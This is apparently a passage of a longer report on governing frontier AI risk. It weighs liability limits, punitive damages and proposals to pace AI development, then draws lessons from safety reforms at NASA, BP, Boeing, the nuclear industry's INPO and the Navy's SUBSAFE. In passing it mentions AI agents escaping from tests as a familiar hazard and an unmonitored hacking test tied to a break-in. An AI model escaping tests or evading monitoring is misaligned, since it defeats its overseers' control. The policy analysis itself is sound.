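The threat of a lawsuit can also change a company's decision beforehand, because the company expects to pay for more of the harm. If the owner of the invented plant in the opening section had to pay for all 20 billion of harm, a 1% chance of an accident would be enough to make the owner stop the plant, even though stopping costs 50 million.

Now suppose the owner is worth only 1 billion. It cannot lose more than that, so its expected loss is 10 million and it carries on. Full liability makes it stop only if it is worth more than 5 billion. In general, a company worth *W* can pay for at most the fraction *W* / *H* of a harm *H*. Even a developer worth $1 trillion could pay for no more than 5% of a catastrophe costing $20 trillion. The worst catastrophes might also leave no courts in which to sue.

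Compulsory insurance helps up to a point. American reactor owners must carry it and help pay for one another's accidents, up to a total of about $16 billion, but the Fukushima accident cost well over $100 billion.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has suggested making developers pay for possible catastrophes in advance, through punitive damages for smaller accidents that reveal a much larger risk. If there were 100 such accidents for every $10 trillion catastrophe, each would carry an extra $100 billion in damages, enough to make any developer careful. But a court would have to guess the ratio. If it assumed too few accidents per catastrophe, the damages could bankrupt a company over a minor incident or make it stop too readily, as PG&E did.

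No American state has gone nearly that far. According to *California Governor's Report Sidesteps AI Liability* (Stein and Harris, 2025), California's SB 1047 would have made developers liable only for mass casualties or damage above $500 million. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, and Stein and Harris complain that the expert report he then commissioned did not seriously consider liability. People harmed by AI can still sue under ordinary law, but they may struggle to prove which developer's mistake caused the harm.

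### The proposals to pace AI development

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted its role in the break-in, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The tools would let governments slow AI down if they later decided to.

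Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI supported him. His November plan would require risk assessments and outside testing, and would put evaluators inside the companies. It would also let the government block risky training and enforce the wait of 60 to 90 days. Of all these mechanisms, the plan comes closest to giving outsiders the power to stop work inside a developer, because officials could act before a release or an accident.

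Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". He had some grounds for suspicion. In late September, leading AI executives met Trump to endorse a federal approach that favours self-regulation, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026). Large companies can also afford tests and lawyers that new competitors cannot, and they would advise the officials who wrote the rules.

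The compulsory wait is harder to explain as an attack on smaller rivals, because it would apply first to whoever had the strongest model, and Anthropic is among the leaders. Exempting small developers from the other rules would answer much of the remaining objection. SB 53 already applies its main duties only to companies with revenue above $500 million. A rule that benefits the company that proposed it can still be a good one.

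A more worrying objection is that the government may use such a power badly. Many security experts thought the Fable 5 order was out of proportion to the flaw. Officials could also block a company they disliked, or approve a dangerous model because the military wanted it. Requiring officials to publish their reasons and allowing a quick appeal to a court would reduce these risks, though even a quick appeal takes time and much of the evidence might be secret.

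Officials would also need a standard for deciding what to block. British nuclear regulation has used safety cases since 1965. These put the burden of proof on the operator, which must argue, with evidence, that its system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) warns that AI researchers have borrowed only part of the method. They typically argue that a finished model is safe to release because tests have found nothing wrong. Aircraft engineers also have to show that they made safe choices throughout the design. A regulator that accepted arguments based only on tests of finished models would learn little about a model still in training.

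Delay also postpones benefits. Suppose, generously, that a 90-day wait holds back medical advances that would save 1,000 lives a day, so 90,000 people die who would have lived. If the danger is a catastrophe that would kill all eight billion people alive, the wait is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of that by more than about 1 in 90,000. If the danger is an accident that would kill a million people, the wait must lower the chance by more than nine percentage points, which is much harder to believe. People who disagree about compulsory waits may therefore mostly disagree about how bad the worst outcome could be.

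Amodei himself takes the objection about foreign competitors most seriously. If a rival abroad is six months behind, each 90-day wait gives up half the lead. The loss would be smaller if the rival progresses partly by copying American models, since a wait would leave it less to copy. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, also points out that anyone can already download countless AI models, many of them from overseas. An American order could not recall those models.

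In September, Wiener and the legislators behind the New York and Illinois laws urged developers to negotiate a pacing agreement among themselves and have outsiders check that each kept to it, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). They said they were asking the companies because AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act.

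## Which reforms of safety culture have lasted?

Until governments can act faster, much depends on whether AI developers will stop dangerous work voluntarily. After an accident, leaders often promise a new safety culture that would lead their organisation to do so. NASA, BP and Boeing all made such promises and then had another serious failure. The companies that run American nuclear plants made a similar promise after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 and have not had a meltdown since.

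### NASA after Challenger

After losing Challenger in 1986, NASA redesigned the booster joints, moved control of the shuttle to its headquarters and opened a safety office there. The Presidential Commission had asked for an office with direct authority over safety throughout the agency, but the new office lacked it. Safety staff at NASA's centres still got most of their funding from the programmes they checked. Congress's auditors criticised this arrangement in 1990, but NASA never changed it, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003).

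Other safeguards shrank over time. In the decade before 2003 the shuttle programme lost 40% of its purchasing power. NASA transferred much of its safety work to a contractor and cut its own compulsory inspections by more than half. In 1999 a review team warned that the programme was using past success to justify taking more risk. By then the shuttle had flown for more than a decade without losing another crew, so the cuts probably looked harmless.

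On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank during the launch of the space shuttle Columbia and hit the shuttle's left wing. Foam had been striking shuttles for 22 years, and managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem. Engineers had never seen a strike this large and asked for military images of the wing. Managers cancelled the first request and told the engineers to demonstrate a "mandatory need" for them. Without images, the engineers could not show that the damage was dangerous. On 1 February, hot gas entered the wing during re-entry and the shuttle broke apart, killing all seven people on board.

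The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that schedule pressure, a silent safety programme and too little concern about unexpected damage "had returned to NASA". That wording partly overstates what the reforms after Challenger achieved, because NASA had never made its safety staff financially independent. The technical repair did last, and the redesigned boosters flew without another failure like Challenger's until the shuttle retired in 2011.

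The board asked for an independent technical authority that alone could waive technical requirements and would decide what counted as an anomaly. Headquarters would fund it directly, according to the extract published by Spaceflight Now. NASA gave the role to named senior engineers, who had an equal say with programme managers in disputes about human safety. A review group judged that NASA had met the intent of the board's management recommendations, SpaceRef reported.

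After about a year, a new administrator moved the authority into NASA's ordinary engineering departments, whose engineers still did not answer to programme managers. NASA later had three technical authorities, for engineering, safety and health, according to NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs*.

### What the Starliner investigators found

In June 2024 Boeing's Starliner capsule carried two astronauts to the International Space Station on its first flight with a crew. NASA had hired both Boeing and SpaceX so that it would still have a spacecraft if one had to stop flying. SpaceX had been carrying crews since 2020. Starliner's thrusters had failed on both of its earlier test flights, and NASA accepted the risk of more failures without resolving whether the thrusters could withstand the heat they would face. As the capsule approached the station, five thrusters failed and it no longer had full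 control. The crew and controllers recovered four of them and docked.

NASA spent a summer deciding whether the astronauts could come home in Starliner. In February 2026, it published an investigation that drew on 66 interviews. The investigators wrote that leaders at NASA's Commercial Crew Program and Boeing had conveyed that they were willing to accept risk. As a result, finishing the mission seemed to many people to matter more than "a thorough assessment of crew safety risks", according to a passage quoted in Roberto (2026), *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure*.

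The Space Review's *We failed them* reports that the investigators named three root causes: NASA's hands-off approach to the contract, Boeing's inadequate systems engineering, and a culture in the crew programme of accepting greater risk in order to have two successful providers. According to the summary, as quoted by SpaceQ (2026), this culture "prioritized provider success over technical rigor".

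These findings do not establish that leaders knowingly put Starliner ahead of the astronauts. The first describes an impression, and the investigators also found that crew safety was "the primary focus of discussion" throughout the mission.

NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, went further than the investigators. According to NASA, he said the agency had let its goal of having two providers influence engineering and operational decisions. He wrote to staff that advocacy for the programme "exceeded reasonable bounds" (SpacePolicyOnline, *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming*, 2026), and said concern for Starliner's reputation had influenced NASA's failure to declare a serious mishap at the time (Space.com, *NASA shakes up leadership of human spaceflight program*). Isaacman was criticising decisions made before he took office, and he had twice flown on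 SpaceX's capsule, so the investigators' narrower wording is safer to rely on. Boeing said it had "driven significant cultural changes" since the flight.

Some of Columbia's problems had come back. Some staff felt they had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. The technical authorities were among those who felt leaders undervalued or ignored them, and one interviewee compared opposing the majority to "pushing a rock uphill". But this time the objections had an effect. NASA's governance process forced more analysis, and in September the agency brought Starliner home without a crew. Another thruster failed on the way down, and one more failure would have caused an accident that killed anyone aboard.

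The reforms after Columbia may deserve some credit for NASA's decision not to bring its astronauts home on Starliner. NASA also had an easier choice than in 2003, because the astronauts could wait on the station for a SpaceX capsule. Columbia's managers were convinced, without studying the question, that they could do nothing for a damaged shuttle. NASA had been too tolerant of Starliner because it wanted two providers, but having another provider also made it much easier to refuse to use Starliner.

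NASA took 21 months to classify the Starliner flight as a serious mishap, according to its inspector general's *NASA’s Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*. A week after publishing the investigation, NASA replaced the heads of space operations and the crew programme with their deputies, but it did not link the change to Starliner (SpacePolicyOnline's *Two Top NASA Spaceflight Leaders Replaced*).

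In September 2026 NASA recommitted to Starliner and to having two providers, and it plans the next crewed flight for 2028 (WUSF, *NASA and Boeing committed to Starliner astronaut missions after capsule fixes*, 2026). An uncrewed flight should come first, in January 2027 (Emily B, *Starliner to Return to Flight by January, Fly Crew in 2028*, 2026). Wanting a backup is reasonable, but it will keep pushing managers towards the same mistake. The distant date for the crewed flight may help, because in the five years before the 2024 flight, staff spent 41 months within six months of a planned launch.

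### BP and Boeing fixed the last accident

On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. A panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, found that BP had mistaken a falling rate of personal injuries for evidence that its refineries were safe. Counting falls and cuts does little to help managers judge whether a tank is about to overflow with fuel. BP accepted the panel's recommendations in 2007, and its new chief executive, Tony Hayward, promised to focus "like a laser" on safety.

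On 20 April 2010, gas from a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico exploded on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon, killing 11 people and causing a huge oil spill. Managers from BP and the rig's owner, Transocean, were visiting that day, partly to praise the crew for seven years without an injury serious enough to keep anyone off work for a day.

The blowout shows that BP had not applied the lesson from its refineries to drilling. It does not prove that the refinery reforms had failed, because Baker's panel had examined only BP's five American refineries. But there were signs of trouble at the Texas City refinery too. In 2009 the US workplace safety regulator proposed a record $87 million fine, alleging that BP had not fixed hazards there as it had agreed to. BP disputed this and later settled for about $50 million.

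Boeing's reforms had a similar gap. After the 737 MAX crashes, the company created a safety committee on its board, made its engineers report to the chief engineer instead of to business managers, and expanded a system that lets employees report concerns. On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX flown by Alaska Airlines. Nobody died. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel to make a repair and put it back without its four bolts, and nobody had recorded the removal.

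The National Transportation Safety Board blamed Boeing for failing to give factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight. It also faulted the FAA for ineffective supervision. Boeing said it regretted the accident and was continuing to strengthen safety and quality. The reforms had given design engineers more independence, but this failure happened on the factory floor.

An expert panel appointed by the FAA had been studying Boeing's safety culture since early 2023. Most of its evidence therefore came from before the blowout, when hindsight could not have affected what employees said. The panel found a "disconnect" between senior managers and the rest of the staff. Frequent changes to procedures confused employees, and some doubted that they could report problems without retaliation. Boeing had made it harder for managers to punish employees who did certification work for the FAA,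 but managers could still do so through decisions about pay and furloughs.

### Three Mile Island and the industry's own inspectors

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water. About half the reactor's core melted, although little radiation escaped. The same kind of valve had stuck at the Davis-Besse plant 18 months earlier, where operators made a similar mistake but caught it in time. Nobody had passed the lesson on to the staff at Three Mile Island.

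That December the plants' owners founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which collects such lessons and inspects every American nuclear plant about once every two years. Its teams include experienced staff from other companies' plants. INPO does not publish its ratings, but it shares them with the industry's chief executives at a yearly meeting, so the head of a poorly rated plant has to face the others. A poor rating can also raise a plant's insurance premiums. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees argued that owners accepted this system because they thought another meltdown anywhere could ruin the industry.

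American reactors produced about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and 91% in 2010. Unplanned automatic shutdowns per reactor fell from about seven a year to fewer than one.

Changes besides INPO's work also helped improve American nuclear plants. The NRC demanded better equipment and training after 1979, operators gained experience, and some of the worst plants closed. Financial incentives also mattered. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in 2012 that selling plants into competitive electricity markets and bringing them under fewer owners was associated with a 10% rise in output. Because INPO inspected every plant, researchers have no uninspected American plants to use for comparison.

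The record on meltdowns is also hard to interpret, because the lack of a second American meltdown since Three Mile Island in 1979 could reflect safer reactors or a rate that was low all along. American power reactors had run for roughly 500 reactor-years before the accident, and they have run for roughly 4,500 since. If the true rate had stayed at one meltdown per 500 reactor-years, the chance of no second meltdown would be about 1 in 8,000. But if the rate had always been one per 5,000, that chance would be about 40%.

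Peer pressure may also need a regulator's backing. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant for years with little effect before the NRC ordered it to shut down in 1987. INPO's president then sent the owner a scathing letter, which helped push out its top executives. INPO also did not prevent the damage at Davis-Besse, although its teams must have visited while acid was eating through the reactor's lid.

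### Does a better safety climate prevent accidents?

There is also statistical evidence, mostly about everyday injuries. Researchers ask workers how seriously their employer takes safety, call the answers the "safety climate", and compare them with accident records. Sharon Clarke's 2006 meta-analysis of earlier studies found a correlation of about −0.22 between safety climate and accidents. In 2009 Michael Christian and colleagues found a stronger correlation, about −0.39, when they compared groups of workers instead of individuals. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in accidents associated with safety climate, about 5% and 15%.

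The link between safety climate and injuries probably exists partly because injuries worsen the climate. Jeremy Beus and colleagues found in 2010 that injuries predicted an organisation's safety climate better than its climate predicted injuries. People who have seen colleagues get hurt may conclude that their employer doesn't care.

The results may not apply to disasters. Deepwater Horizon had an excellent injury record before its well blew out. The habits that prevent falls are different from the decisions that keep a well under control. Direct evidence on disasters would take far too long to collect. Suppose a good culture halves the rate of disasters from one per 1,000 plant-years to one per 2,000. To detect the difference reliably, researchers would need about 50,000 plant-years of records from plants with a good culture and as many from plants without one. All the world's nuclear power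 reactors have run for a total of only about 20,000 reactor-years.

### Why a culture is hard to install

Kroll and colleagues report the sociologist Susan Silbey's warning that engineers often treat culture like an operating system they can install. They agree with her, and describe culture as what makes a safe action seem possible and legitimate. For example, it may allow a junior pilot to overrule a senior one. Whether that decision stands depends on whether the organisation has already decided to accept a small loss to avoid a catastrophe. Kroll and colleagues think an organisation should agree beforehand which concerns will be decisive, instead of arguing about each one as it arises.

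The Starliner meetings support Kroll and colleagues' argument. People objected, and NASA had official channels for objections, but nobody had decided in advance what result would rule out bringing the crew home in the capsule. Kroll and colleagues also cite experiments in which appointing a devil's advocate did little good when the dissent was not genuine, so a company cannot solve the problem just by assigning someone to disagree.

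Culture still matters, because a rule that anyone may halt a test is useless if nobody dares to use it. Distrust can also weaken a sensible procedure, as it did with Boeing's reporting system.

The risk researcher David Manheim argues that AI companies are especially badly placed to build a safety culture. Safety cultures usually depend on agreement about what the dangers are, which AI developers lack. People also pay more attention to dangers that could hurt them personally, but most of the harm from AI is rare, lies in the future or falls on others. Many AI researchers come from universities, where few people worry about the risks of their work, or from start-ups that prize speed. Airlines and nuclear operators know that a serious accident will halt operations, but AI companies have had little reason to expect this.

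Manheim also wrote in 2023 that the checklists and drills other industries use to keep safety in people's minds don't suit most AI risks. This is less true now, because agents escaping from tests have become a familiar hazard, and developers can rehearse detecting and stopping them. Manheim recommends audits and deliberate attempts to make systems fail, but warns that these become a formality at a company that does not already care about safety.

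### What the lasting reforms had in common

The Columbia board looked for organisations that had managed dangerous technology well for decades, and two of its three examples came from the US Navy. One was SUBSAFE, a programme to prevent flooding that the Navy started in 1963, two months after the submarine Thresher sank with 129 people on board. The engineers responsible for its requirements do not report to the managers responsible for cost and schedule, and a separate group checks compliance. Waivers are rare, budget cuts hardly affect the programme, and staff still study the loss of the Thresher. The Navy has lost one submarine since, the Scorpion in 1968. A recent overhaul had left out safety-critical work so that the Scorpion could return to service sooner, according to Kroll and colleagues, but investigators never established for certain why it sank.

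NASA's first reform lacked this separation, so its safety staff were in a weak position to resist when the shuttle programme had to save money. The board's third example, the Aerospace Corporation, independently checks rockets for the US Air Force and faces no cost or schedule pressure. Rockets launched under this system failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% in the commercial sector, although the two groups may have differed in other ways.

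INPO and SUBSAFE also keep checking after people have forgotten the accident. INPO's inspectors return every two years even if a plant has a perfect record, whereas NASA reduced its inspections as safe flights accumulated. BP and Boeing had concentrated their reforms on the part of the company that caused the previous disaster, and they failed again too soon for forgetting to be the main explanation. OpenAI had a similar gap in 2026, when it monitored many of its main training runs but not its hacking tests.

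Formal independence is not enough, since NASA's technical authorities had it in 2024 and still felt ignored. About half a dozen cases that differ in many ways cannot establish which feature matters most. The Navy does not sell anything, and American nuclear plant operators faced little competition when they founded INPO, so being strict was easier for both than it is for an AI company.

If Rees is right about why the nuclear industry policed itself, AI developers will police themselves only if each expects to suffer from the others' accidents. At present, a disaster at one company might bring its rivals new customers. A law that made every leading developer pause after a serious accident at any of them would change that, but it would also give them all a reason to hide accidents.
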